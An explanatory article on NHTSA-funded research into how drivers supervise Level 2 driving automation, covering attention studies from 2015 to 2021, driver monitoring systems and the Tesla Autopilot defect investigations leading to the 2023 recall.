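# NHTSA research on driver engagement and misuse of Level 2 driving automation

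## What Level 2 automation asks of drivers and how NHTSA studies it

Level 2 driving automation controls both the steering and the speed of a car while the driver supervises at all times and remains responsible for the driving. It usually combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the vehicle in front, with lane centring, which steers continuously to keep the car in the middle of its lane. Carmakers have sold such systems since the mid-2010s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that oversees the safety of passenger cars, pays for research on how well drivers supervise these systems and investigates crashes in which drivers may have failed to do so. Both the research and the investigations focus on driver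 engagement, which means the driver's attention to the road and readiness to act. Researchers usually measure engagement by drivers' eyes, hands and response times.

### The division of work

SAE International, an association of engineers, defines the levels of driving automation in its standard *J3016* (2018). They run from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. The standard divides driving into six real-time tasks: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the surroundings, which includes recognising objects and events and preparing to respond; carrying out the response; planning manoeuvres; and making the car conspicuous with lights and signals. It excludes choosing the destination and route. A Level 2 system steers, accelerates and brakes, and does the limited detection those tasks need, such as finding the lane markings and the car ahead, while the driver does the rest.

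SAE Update (2022), the association's newsletter, gives free-flowing motorway traffic and fair weather as typical conditions for Level 2. Once the driver switches on both features, the car follows the bends and slows when the vehicle ahead slows, while the driver's feet are off the pedals. But the driver still has to notice debris in the lane or a car about to merge without looking, judge whether the system will cope, and brake or steer if it won't. The system may fail without warning, which *Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving* (Campbell, Brown and colleagues, 2018) calls a "silent failure". Its example is a car that follows lane markings incorrectly and drifts onto the shoulder. An inattentive driver would not notice until the tyres hit the rumble strip.

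On the same motorway, a Level 3 system would perform all six tasks under set conditions, such as in a traffic jam, and the driver could stop watching the road. If the car came to a crash scene it could not handle, the system would issue a request to intervene, a signal telling the driver to take control, and would keep driving for at least several seconds while the driver got ready. SAE International compares this to a ringing telephone, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 driver needs only that kind of receptiveness, while a Level 2 driver must already be monitoring and cannot wait for an alert.

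Drivers can monitor the road without watching it constantly. In ordinary cars they glance away to tune a radio or read a sign and still drive competently. SAE International accepts this, so researchers have to work out how long a glance away is too long. The SAE levels also describe the driver's role rather than how the driver actually behaves. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the current version of the standard, someone who fails to watch the road with adaptive cruise control on still has the role of driver. A Level 2 label therefore describes what the designer expects of the driver, and researchers need experiments to find out whether drivers meet that expectation.

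### Why supervising can be harder than driving

Campbell and colleagues write that humans are poor at vigilance and monitoring tasks, and Level 2 automation turns driving into one. People who steer and brake constantly make small corrections, and they learn something about the car and the road from each one. Without that work, drivers face long stretches in which nothing happens, interrupted on rare occasions by an event that needs immediate action. They get bored, fall what the researchers call "out of the loop", and become slower to detect a failure and take back control.

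In a simulator study by Young and Stanton (2007), which Campbell and colleagues cite, drivers using adaptive cruise control took 1.0 to 1.5 seconds longer to brake than drivers who controlled their following distance themselves. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 31 metres each second. The experiment automated only speed, so it concerns Level 1 rather than Level 2. Stanton and colleagues (2001) studied adaptive cruise control and lane centring together, and found that drivers were less able to take back control in an emergency braking scenario when both were on.

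Over-trust means relying on a system for more than it can do. It develops partly because the system usually works. A driver whose car has held its lane for two hours has good reason to expect it to continue. Automation complacency, which tends to follow, means checking the system less because it has rarely needed checking. Experience at the wheel does not necessarily correct over-trust. Campbell and colleagues point out that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system doing the same job may look identical to the average driver. The difference shows when something goes wrong, which does not happen on most drives.

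Mode confusion is a separate problem, in which the driver is wrong about which features are on. Lane centring may switch itself off while cruise control keeps holding the speed, and if the driver misses the change, nobody is steering the car. Messages help, but not all drivers act on them. In a simulator study by Toffetti and colleagues (2009), 15% of drivers did not take back control when a message warned that the automation was about to deactivate.

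In 2018, Campbell and colleagues acknowledged that it was uncertain how much of this applied to ordinary Level 2 driving. Nobody yet knew how well drivers sustain attention over long Level 2 journeys, and some of the evidence came from studies of aircraft and unmanned vehicles. One aviation experiment, by Parasuraman and colleagues (1991), provided contrary evidence. People supervised three flight functions that switched between automatic and manual control every ten minutes, and performance improved, with no penalty on the return to manual control. Crash data do not settle the matter either. The Congressional Research Service reports analyses in which Level 2 and Level 3 vehicles had lower crash rates than human-driven ones over the same mileage, but warns that the roads and driving conditions may have differed. Crash rates also don't measure attention, so supervising could be harder even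 if Level 2 cars do not crash more often.

### What the 2018 guidance recommends

Campbell and colleagues wrote for the engineers who design a car's displays, alerts and controls. For Level 2, they recommend that the car show its status at all times so the driver knows which mode it is in. When a driver asks to switch the automation on, the car should acknowledge the request within a quarter of a second, a limit they take from an international standard. Without this feedback, a driver may let go of the wheel before the system has taken over.

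The guidance also recommends encouraging drivers to keep watching the road ahead. One method is the attention prompt, a signal telling an inattentive driver to look back at the road, whether or not the automation has a problem. Another is to ask drivers for a response from time to time. In experiments mentioned in the guidance, drivers responded using elbow switches, foot switches or a touch on the wheel.

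The guidance also recommends alerting drivers to failures and limitations. A message to take control should reach more than one sense, for example through sound and vibration, and at Level 2 it must convey urgency because the driver has to act immediately. However, a car can't warn the driver of a silent failure, because it doesn't detect one. The driver then has to rely on their own attention, which is where the guidance is least specific. The guidance has no legal force and is presented as a beginning step in a fast-moving field.

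### Inattention, misunderstanding and misuse

Drivers fall short of the Level 2 role for different reasons, and what might help depends on the reason.

Inattentive drivers know what they are supposed to do but lapse, as when a driver an hour into a motorway trip reads a text message and then answers it. Automation seems to encourage such non-driving tasks. In a simulator study described by Campbell and colleagues, Carsten and colleagues (2012) found that drivers with automated speed and steering ate, listened to the radio and watched DVDs, and that drivers paid less attention to the road as the level of automation increased.

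A driver who misunderstands the system, by contrast, may be paying attention and still fail to step in when needed, expecting the car to act. Kazi and colleagues (2007) studied drivers' ideas about adaptive cruise control over ten days in a simulator. They had specifically told participants that the system did not include collision avoidance, but 33% still described it as part of the system, some apparently confusing it with the way the system keeps its distance from the car in front. *Driver Assistance Technologies* (2024), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, cites a survey in which 27% to 79% of consumers, depending on the technology, had misperceptions about the limits of crash avoidance technologies in their own vehicles. Those technologies are features such as automatic emergency braking, so the figures are only indirect evidence about Level 2. Better information is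 the natural remedy, and NHTSA has since added an explanation of the driver's responsibilities under partial automation to its website.

A driver who hangs a weight on the steering wheel to imitate a hand is deliberately misusing the system. Information will do little to stop this, because the driver already knows the rule.

Sources use the terms "misuse" and "abuse" differently. SAE International counts over-reliance due to complacency as misuse or abuse, although a complacent driver may intend nothing wrong. In the older research that Campbell and colleagues draw on, "abuse" means designers automating a task without regard for the effect on human performance. The more useful term for a regulator is foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside a system's intended purpose that its maker could have expected. Such use may count towards finding a safety defect, which became important in the investigations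 of Tesla's Autopilot.

### Hands on the wheel and eyes on the road

A driver monitoring system infers whether the driver is attentive by sensing hands on the wheel, tracking the face and eyes with a camera, or both. NHTSA's *Driver Interactions with Driver Assistance Technologies*, a plan for an on-road study, contrasts two cars that monitor drivers differently.

The 2019 Honda Odyssey minivan requires periodic steering input from the driver, which was the more common approach at the time. Steering input doesn't show where the driver is looking, so a driver who steers with one hand and reads a phone in the other can satisfy the system. A weight on the wheel may satisfy it too. The system can also fail to detect an attentive driver who rests both hands so lightly on the wheel on a straight road that the car registers no input.

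General Motors took the other approach with Super Cruise, which the agency studied in the 2018 Cadillac CT6. A camera films the driver's face, and the car warns the driver if they do not appear to be looking consistently at the road. According to NHTSA, the system tracked head position as a proxy for gaze. It could therefore miss a driver who keeps their head up but looks down at a phone. Even perfect eye tracking would not detect a driver who looks straight ahead while thinking about something else, or show whether the driver's hands are free to steer.

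In *An Update on NHTSA's Ongoing Human Factors Research Activities*, Lucaites distinguishes how reliably a monitor measures a driver's behaviour from how validly anyone can infer the driver's state from that behaviour. A sensor might record every touch of the wheel and still be a poor guide to attention. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment; Driver Monitoring System* (2025), NHTSA proposes a new study of these systems and argues for judging a monitor together with the roads on which the automation works, the car's response to disengagement and the known ways of cheating the monitor.

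### Who does what at NHTSA

NHTSA's Office of Vehicle Safety Research runs the research and contracts out much of it. The Battelle Memorial Institute produced the 2018 guidance under contract. Another contractor, the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, hosts the data from the agency's 100-Car study, a naturalistic driving study that followed 100 drivers for a year. Such studies use cameras and sensors to record people's ordinary driving, with no experimenter in the car.

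The contractors' reports carry a disclaimer that the findings are the authors' own and not necessarily those of NHTSA or its parent department. It appears in both the 2018 guidance and *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (2015), a report of driver experiments. A result in these reports is therefore not agency policy just because NHTSA's name is on the cover.

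Under the Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995, federal agencies must also get approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office, before they collect certain information from the public, including through studies. The law is meant to make agencies show that the information will be useful and that they are not wasting people's time. The agency first publishes its plan and takes comments for 60 days. NHTSA estimated that participants in the monitoring study it proposed in August 2025 would spend a total of 946 hours, including three minutes each on a grip strength test. The process takes time, but it puts a study's design on the public record before the results are known.

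A different part of the agency, the Office of Defects Investigation, investigates possible safety defects and can press a manufacturer to recall vehicles. NHTSA receives complaints from drivers, dealers, police and manufacturers. Since 2021, a standing order has also required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which Level 2 or higher automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The Congressional Research Service reports that investigations generally last 4 to 18 months. In a recall, the manufacturer must notify owners and pay for the remedy, which may be an over-the-air software update.

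A recall binds only one manufacturer, so to require something of every new car, NHTSA has to write it into a Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard. This is done through rulemaking, which involves proposals, public comment and a final rule, and can take years. In July 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed a dozen rulemakings on vehicle automation dating back to 2018. NHTSA had finished one, on protecting the occupants of vehicles with Level 3 to 5 systems. Only one of the twelve, on crash reporting, dealt with Level 2. NHTSA said the planned comparison of the Honda and the Cadillac did not support any current rulemaking.

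## Three NHTSA studies of drivers using Level 2 systems

The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute ran three studies for NHTSA, published in 2015, 2018 and 2021, of people driving with speed and steering both automated. In the 2015 study, on a test track, people busy with email often failed to notice that the car was leaving its lane. In the 2018 study, on public roads, drivers supervised the automation fairly well. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers asked people to do.

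### Distracted drivers on a test track, 2015

For NHTSA's 2015 test-track report, 25 people each spent 90 minutes in a Chevrolet Malibu with a prototype Level 2 system, on a General Motors track in Michigan with other traffic. An experimenter in the car handed them cards with tablet tasks, such as emailing someone a question or looking up a fact on the web. Every few minutes the car issued a request to intervene. Each time it displayed the words "take steering" with a yellow or flashing red light, and half the time the seat also vibrated.

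Drivers took control in 1.3 seconds on average when the seat vibrated and in 4.8 seconds when it did not. At 60 miles per hour, a car travels about 94 metres in the extra 3.5 seconds. People looking down at a tablet can easily miss a light on the dashboard, but they feel the seat vibrate. The colour of the light made a difference only without the vibration, when drivers took 2.9 seconds to respond to red and 6.3 seconds to respond to yellow. One driver carried on with a task for 31 seconds before reacting to a yellow light.

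At the end of the session, the experimenter made the car drift out of its lane, and the red light and seat vibration came on as the drift began. None of the drivers had been looking at the road, yet they took control in 1.2 seconds on average. They were responding to the signal, so their reaction time is weak evidence about whether they would have noticed the drift on their own.

The second experiment did test that. Fifty-six people drove a Cadillac SRX, also with a prototype system, in three one-hour sessions with the same kinds of task. The car drifted twice, in different sessions, once with a request to intervene and once without, which is the "silent failure" that the 2018 design guidance warns about. If the driver had not responded by the time the car was fully in the next lane, which took 3 to 5 seconds, the experimenter told them to steer. The experimenter had to do this in 1 of 54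 drifts with a request and 23 of 49 without one. Drivers who noticed an unannounced drift without being told took 4.4 seconds on average to regain control.

The same experiment compared attention prompts. One group received a prompt after looking away from the road for 2 seconds, another after 7 seconds, and a third received none. Each prompt began with a light. If the driver did not look up, the seat began to vibrate 5 seconds later, and a continuous sound started 5 seconds after that. The sound stopped only when the driver took the wheel.

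The researchers measured the share of time drivers spent on driving-related glances while they were busy with a task. In the 15 seconds before a prompt, the share was 35% in the 2-second group and 17% in the 7-second group. At randomly chosen moments in the group without prompts, it was 18%. The share rose to 28% after a 7-second prompt but did not rise after a 2-second prompt. The early prompts apparently kept attention from falling as low, though the 2-second group still looked away from the driving about two thirds of the time. Some of the improvement after 7-second prompts results from how the comparison was set up, because the system issued those prompts only when drivers had just spent 7 seconds looking elsewhere.

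The experiment could not show whether prompts would have helped the drivers who missed an unannounced drift, because the researchers had switched the prompts off for those drifts to simulate the steering and the monitoring failing together. In the first session, drivers who had been getting prompts reacted sooner to an unannounced drift than drivers who had not, but the researchers found no such difference in later sessions.

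### Primary task reversal

Drivers also became slower to respond to the prompts, taking 2.4 seconds in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Some ignored the light and waited for the vibration. The researchers had added a sound because drivers in pilot tests ignored both, but some drivers in the experiment ignored the sound too until they had finished what they were doing.

The researchers call this "primary task reversal". Drivers usually treat driving as their main task, even when a text message distracts them. After a reversal, they treat an email as the main task and the car's signals as interruptions, so they put off responding to the signals until they finish the email. This would explain why a prompt can fail even when the driver has clearly noticed it.

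The report also offers a simpler explanation, that people got used to the prompts. The car was working normally when a prompt came on, and nothing bad happened to those who ignored it. The researchers compare this to a driver who keeps going with the low-fuel light on, knowing there are miles left in the tank. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be right, but they have different remedies. If drivers are reluctant to leave a task unfinished, a prompt may need a real consequence, such as locking them out of the automation. If they have learned that prompts are usually unimportant, issuing more of them could make matters worse.

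A more basic objection is that the experimenter kept giving people tasks, usually within a minute of the last one, and nobody explained to them why the prompts appeared. Understandably, they treated the tasks as their job. The researchers acknowledge this and describe the experiments as a severe but realistic case. The results show what can happen once a driver is absorbed in something else, but not how often drivers choose to become that absorbed. The report recommended a naturalistic driving study to find out how people behave on real roads.

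### Four weeks on public roads, 2018

In its contract for the next study, NHTSA cited the track experiments and asked whether response times on the road were consistent with them. For *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, Russell, Blanco and colleagues (2018) lent cars for four weeks each to 120 people around Washington, DC, who were aged 25 to 54 and had long commutes. The study used ten cars, two each of the Audi Q7, Infiniti Q50, Mercedes-Benz E350, Tesla Model S and Volvo XC90. Cameras recorded the road, the driver's face, hands and feet, and the instrument display. The researchers paid drivers for the miles they drove, with nothing extra for using the automation.

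The participants drove 216,585 miles, 70,384 of them with both steering and speed automated. The researchers drew about 3,400 clips of 15 seconds each from the recordings, all from driving above 40 miles per hour on roads where the automation was available. Drivers were doing some non-driving task in 60% of the clips with both features on, 62% with one on and 65% with neither. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and its direction was the opposite of what the track experiments would suggest. Texting and browsing on a phone were just as common without the automation as with it.

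"Non-driving task" is a broad category here. The most common one was talking to a passenger, which takes far less attention from the road than reading a message does. The second most common was adjusting or checking the instrument panel. Russell and colleagues consider this consistent with supervision, since the panel shows whether the automation is on, but the category also includes adjusting the radio or heating when reviewers could not tell which control the driver was using. Where drivers looked is a more direct measure of their attention. During non-driving tasks, their eyes were off the road 13.2% of the time with both features on and 11.7% with neither, a difference that was not statistically significant.

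Drivers also chose when to use the automation, and they used it more on interstates and less in rain or heavy traffic. The clips recorded with it on therefore came from easier driving. The researchers adjusted for road type, traffic and weather, but could not adjust for everything that might lead a driver to switch it on.

Some drivers also broke the carmakers' rules for using the features. In 247 of the 1,295 clips with both features on, or 19%, the driver was on an unsuitable road, was driving in rain or had both hands off the wheel. Hands-off driving was the least common of the three, with 45 clips. No driver in the sampled clips had attached an object to the wheel to simulate hands on it.

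### The 449 requests to intervene

The researchers sampled 449 requests to intervene. Most differed from those on the test track and worked more like attention prompts, because four of the five car models issued them after detecting no steering input for a while. The fifth issued them when the car was crossing a lane marking. None of the sampled requests came during a crash or near-crash, so the study has no response times for a real emergency.

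In 331 cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel, so the car was often asking for something the driver was already doing. This may be why drivers complained that the requests were confusing or annoying. In the other 118 cases the driver's hands were off the wheel, and the outcomes were as follows:

- In 83 cases the driver put a hand back within 5 seconds, taking 1.79 seconds on average.
- In 12 cases the driver reacted, for example by glancing at the display, but did not take the wheel within 5 seconds.
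- In 23 cases the driver showed no reaction within 5 seconds.

Russell and colleagues emphasise how quickly drivers responded, but their average of 0.94 seconds includes only the drivers who did respond. Of the drivers with their hands off the wheel, 30% did not take hold of it within 5 seconds.

The researchers' explanation is that some drivers were testing the system on purpose. They describe six such cases, all in the first seven days of a driver's loan. In each, the driver was looking ahead in clear daylight, with hands near the wheel or in the lap, and traffic was flowing well. Drivers who tested the system were often explaining it to a passenger. Russell and colleagues consider this testing potentially beneficial because drivers learn firsthand what the car will do. That is plausible for a driver who is watching the road, but testing could also teach people that ignoring a request is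 safe. The six examples are not enough to explain the whole group, because the other 29 cases without a hand on the wheel are not described individually.

Ignoring a request could be dangerous in these cars because it could leave nobody steering. When the researchers tested the five models before lending them out, four switched off automated steering if the driver did not respond, three of them abruptly.

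### How many crashes to expect in 70,384 miles

The study recorded five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes. One crash happened with both features on. The driver tried to enter a buses-only lane and braked, which overrode the automation, before hitting the access gate at low speed. The researchers found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and the use of automation.

| Automation in use | Miles | Crashes | Near-crashes | Events per 1,000 miles |
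|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 70,340 | 1 | 12 | 0.18 |
| One feature | 50,454 | 0 | 11 | 0.22 |
| Neither, above 40 mph | 42,431 | 0 | 7 | 0.16 |
| Neither, below 40 mph | 53,360 | 4 | 36 | 0.75 |

(The first row is 44 miles short of the headline total, a small inconsistency in the original.)

A simple calculation shows how little this says about serious crashes. Assume that drivers have two police-reported crashes per million miles, a round number close to the US average. The expected number in 70,384 miles is then:

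70,384 × 2 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.14

If crashes happen independently at that rate, the chance of seeing none is about 87%. If automation tripled the risk, the expected number of crashes would rise to 0.42, and the chance of seeing none would still be about 66%. A study this size would therefore probably record no police-reported crash whether automation left the risk unchanged or tripled it. To expect even ten such crashes at the ordinary rate, the researchers would have needed five million miles, about 70 times as many as they had. At roughly one death per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths is 0.0007.

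Researchers count near-crashes because they are more common than crashes, but there were still too few to show whether automation changed their rate. Above 40 miles per hour, the rate with both features on was 1.12 times the rate with neither on. With only 13 events in one group and 7 in the other, the approximate 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.45 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with automation halving the rate or nearly tripling it. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because some drivers may have had several events each.

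It is also unclear how well near-crashes represent the crashes that matter most. Nine of the twelve near-crashes with both features on involved hard braking behind another vehicle, and Russell and colleagues think the cruise control might have resolved some of them without the driver's help. None of the crashes or near-crashes resulted from a failure of the automated steering, so the study did not test how ordinary drivers cope with such a failure, which caught nearly half of the drivers on the track unprepared.

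### Changing what drivers expect, 2021

The 2018 drivers had been told to keep their hands on the wheel at all times and had seen a demonstration of what the car could and could not do. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, investigated how much difference such instruction makes. They modified an Infiniti Q50 so they could set its steering capability to high or low, and they trained drivers to expect either a more or a less capable system. The 96 participants fell into four groups, two of which received training that matched the car.

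Participants drove on public roads and then on a test track, where they texted, watched videos or simply drove. Halfway through the track session, they unexpectedly faced either a steering failure, which caused the car to start leaving its lane, or a slow vehicle, revealed when the one ahead of them moved away.

On public roads, drivers whose training had raised their expectations were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, regardless of what the car could do. The same was true on the track just before the surprise. What drivers had heard about the system affected their behaviour even after about an hour of driving, which might have taught them otherwise. Outside an experiment, drivers get their expectations from dealers, owner's manuals and online videos, which do not always agree.

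Neither training nor capability affected how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. Drivers with their hands off the wheel may recover as fast as others, or the study may have been too small to find a difference. If split evenly across four groups and two kinds of surprise, its 96 participants would leave only 12 in each combination. Several drivers in the slow-vehicle event never braked and let the cruise control slow the car. Response time doesn't capture this well, because a driver who waits to see whether the car will brake may be watching closely and still have very little time left if it doesn't.

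After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more, but their stated trust in the system did not change significantly. In the 2015 experiment, by contrast, average trust fell from 6.1 to 5.3 on a seven-point scale after an unannounced drift. Questionnaires seem a poor substitute for observing behavior. The 2018 drivers agreed, on average, that the steering worked well enough for them to do something else at the same time, but they did not multitask more.

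### How far the 2018 result extends

The 2021 findings are one reason for caution about the reassuring 2018 result. Russell and colleagues saw no clear need for extra driver training, but noted that their participants had received a basic course. If instruction alone can change how often people hold the wheel, that course may explain some of the good behaviour in 2018. Buyers who get a hurried introduction to the system, or who buy second-hand and get none, may behave differently.

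Most of the 2018 participants had never driven a car with automated steering. New users may be wary and watch closely, or they may play with the system, as some did in the first week. The researchers found no significant change in non-driving tasks or improper use over the four weeks, which suggests that drivers did not quickly become complacent. However, average trust in the automated speed control rose from 5.6 to 5.9 on a seven-point scale during the loan, and over-trust may take longer than a month to develop. The researchers name the four-week limit as a weakness, since earlier naturalistic studies had followed drivers for months or years.

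On the longest trips in the main study, which averaged 2 hours 40 minutes, drivers were doing a non-driving task in 78% of clips, compared with 61% on shorter trips. Most of the increase came from talking with passengers. The researchers also sent 48 people alone on a four-hour round trip in a Tesla. These drivers did non-driving tasks in 65% of clips with both features on and 73% with neither. During these tasks, they had their eyes off the road 21% of the time with both features on and 16% with neither, but the difference was not significant, and the second group had only 66 clips.

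The participants drove borrowed vehicles that counted as state property, after passing a check of their driving records. Russell and colleagues say this probably gave them a safer group of drivers than the general public. Owners also differ from borrowers because they chose the car, sometimes for its automation, and have years to learn which warnings they can ignore.

The drivers also knew about the cameras. The researchers cite evidence from the 100-Car study that people adapt to recording equipment in less than an hour. Participants in 2018 did not hide everything, since the cameras caught them texting and driving with their hands off the wheel. But the 100-Car drivers were in ordinary cars. Drivers who have just been shown an automated system and told the rules for it might be more conscious of breaking them on film, and the researchers had no unfilmed group for comparison.

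The study's biggest limit may be its cars, which dated from 2015 to 2017 and all needed frequent intervention. The most common complaint about the steering was that it did not keep the car in the middle of the lane, which most of the systems could not do. Some steered only when the car came close to a lane marking, so they fell short of Level 2 as this report defines it. Drivers have to pay attention in cars like these, and Russell and colleagues acknowledge that their result could change as automation improves.

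## The Tesla Autopilot investigations and the 2023 recall

NHTSA's driver studies recorded very few crashes, but the agency's Office of Defects Investigation starts with crashes and works back to what the driver and the car were doing. The office has repeatedly investigated Autopilot since 2016. Autopilot is Tesla's Level 2 system, which combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control for speed and following distance with Autosteer for lane centring.

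### The first investigation, 2016 to 2017

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The weather was clear. The trailer should have been visible for at least seven seconds, according to NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed preliminary evaluation PE16-007. The driver did not brake or steer, and the driver's last recorded action was to raise the cruise speed to 74 miles per hour less than two minutes before the crash.

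The car's automatic emergency braking did not react either. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers, and none had designed their systems to brake for vehicles crossing the car's path. NHTSA therefore judged that Tesla's system had worked as intended, but it still had to consider the driver's attention.

Tesla monitored attention mainly by sensing small forces on the steering wheel. If the car detected no hands for a period that varied with speed, road and traffic, it displayed an attention prompt. A chime followed after 15 seconds and a more insistent one after another 10. If the driver still did nothing for another 5 seconds, the car gradually slowed in its lane. A driver could therefore ignore the prompts for 30 seconds, or about 940 metres at 70 miles per hour, before the car intervened. Putting a hand on the wheel ended the sequence. In September 2016 Tesla revised the timing and added a "strike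 out" rule, under which drivers who did not respond adequately lost Autopilot for the rest of the drive.

NHTSA accepted these safeguards, concluding that Tesla's work appeared to have dealt with any unreasonable risk. The agency had ordered Tesla to describe what misuse it had considered, and learned that Tesla's engineers had anticipated drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA's conclusion was mostly a judgement about Tesla's design process, and the report contains no test of whether drivers who satisfied the monitor were watching the road. Most of the other crashes NHTSA reviewed had developed in less than three or four seconds, so the long distraction in Florida looked unusual. The agency called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable".

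NHTSA also reported that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer. But it counted all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not the driver was using Autopilot, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation. The figure therefore does not show that using Autopilot made driving safer. NHTSA closed the investigation in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but added that this was not a finding that no defect existed.

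### When misuse counts as a defect

US law limits how far a carmaker can blame a crash on a driver who ignored the manual. In a 1975 case about General Motors wheels, a federal appeals court held that a part is defective if it has a significant (more than trivial) number of failures in normal operation, including failures caused by reasonably foreseeable abuse by owners. The court added that the law also protects an owner who is "lackadaisical".

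In an enforcement bulletin issued during the first Tesla investigation, NHTSA (2016) applied this reasoning to automation. In one of its examples, an electronic gear selector doesn't let the driver feel which gear the car is in, so the driver may get out believing it is in park. The mistake is the driver's, but a design that neither warns the driver nor immobilises the car may still pose an unreasonable risk. According to the bulletin, the same may be true of a system that lets drivers give up control but doesn't adequately account for distracted drivers having to take it back. The bulletin is not legally binding, but it shows how the agency interprets the law.

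When NHTSA closed PE16-007 in 2017, it cited both the court case and the bulletin, so it already had the legal argument it would later use against Tesla. But it was not persuaded then that Tesla's safeguards were inadequate.

In 2020 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, criticised Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" after a fatal crash in 2018. It also accused NHTSA of "scant oversight", according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. agency upgrades Tesla Autopilot safety probe, step before possible recall*.

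NHTSA opened a second investigation, PE21-020, in August 2021, after eleven crashes in which Teslas struck vehicles at emergency scenes. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, in June 2022, by which time it was examining sixteen such crashes, all on controlled-access highways. *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022), NHTSA's summary explaining the upgrade, presented evidence much more damaging to Tesla's monitoring. Where video was available, the scene had been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact. In the eleven crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. Yet the cars had registered hands on the wheel in all eleven, and four of the drivers had received no attention prompts since last switching Autopilot on.

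These drivers had done what the monitor required, apparently without tricking it, and still failed to respond to a hazard in front of them. NHTSA found a similar pattern in a broader group of 106 crashes. In about half, the main factor was that the driver did not intervene or intervened ineffectively. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as rain or unsuitable roads. Detailed logs existed for 43 of the crashes, and in 37 of these the driver's hands were on the wheel in the last second before impact, though some drivers may only have grabbed it then.

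NHTSA wrote in the summary that misuse "does not necessarily preclude a system defect", particularly when the design makes the misuse foreseeable.

### What the agency found in 956 crashes

NHTSA closed EA22-002 in April 2024, four months after Tesla agreed to a recall. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an annex to the closing documents, describes a review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators examined 446 in detail, using video, vehicle logs and crash recorders. For the other 510, they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs for some.

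NHTSA investigators set aside 489 crashes, just over half of those they reviewed. Another vehicle was at fault in 165, and 131 had too little information to judge. A further 81 were unrelated to the investigation or happened without Autopilot fully engaged. A test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, was involved in 75, and NHTSA classed the remaining 37 as "other".

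The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups. In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road. In 111, the driver seemed to have accidentally switched off Autosteer by turning the wheel, while the cruise control stayed on. This is the mode confusion that the 2018 design guidance describes. Drivers had little time to recover. In 43 of the 55 such cases that investigators studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off.

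In the other 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these were fatal, killing 14 people. No crash in the other two groups was fatal.

### How long drivers had to react

For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. The distances below assume a constant speed of 70 miles per hour.

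| Time hazard was visible | Crashes | Share | Distance covered at 70 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% | 313 m or more |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% | 156 to 313 m |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% | 63 to 156 m |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% | Less than 63 m |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds. A car travelling at 70 mph covers about 156 metres in that time. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 7 metres per second squared, would stop it in roughly 70 metres, leaving the driver about 2.8 seconds to notice the hazard and start braking.

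On the 2015 test track, drivers took control after an average of 1.3 seconds with a seat vibration and 4.8 seconds without one. A driver who braked after 1.3 seconds would have stopped in time, while one who braked after 4.8 seconds would have started braking about 6 metres from the obstacle. This comparison is rough because the study measured when drivers took the wheel, not when they braked. The car also alerted the drivers in the study, whereas a Level 2 driver may have to notice a hazard unaided. Five seconds is plenty for an attentive driver, but a driver who isn't watching the road may need longer.

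In 135 crashes with data on the driver's response, 82% of the Tesla drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and 78% either did not steer or steered that late. One of the cases NHTSA describes is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Model Y at highway speed hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer. The circumstances closely resembled those of the Florida crash seven years earlier.

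The timings in the table may overstate how long drivers had to react, because a driver may see a vehicle well before realising that it has stopped. The review also covers only crashes, so it excludes drivers who looked up in time. It cannot show how often Autopilot users are inattentive, or whether they are less attentive than people driving without it, who also crash while distracted. The evidence against the monitor is more convincing. Drivers crashed after meeting Tesla's own criteria for engagement, which is a problem however common such crashes are.

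### How Tesla compared with other carmakers

NHTSA also requested information from twelve other manufacturers and tested some competing systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with permissive operation. Autopilot was easy to switch on, did a large share of the steering, and worked on roads where Tesla had not intended it to be used.

The combination matters because a capable system gives drivers fewer reminders that they are needed than the cars in the 2018 road study did, so more of those reminders have to come from the monitor.

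Autopilot also discouraged drivers from helping with the steering. It resisted when they turned the wheel, and Autosteer switched off when they made a correction. The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring while the driver steered, then resumed on their own. A Tesla driver who moved over slightly to give a lorry more room would have to switch Autosteer back on, and might learn not to make such adjustments.

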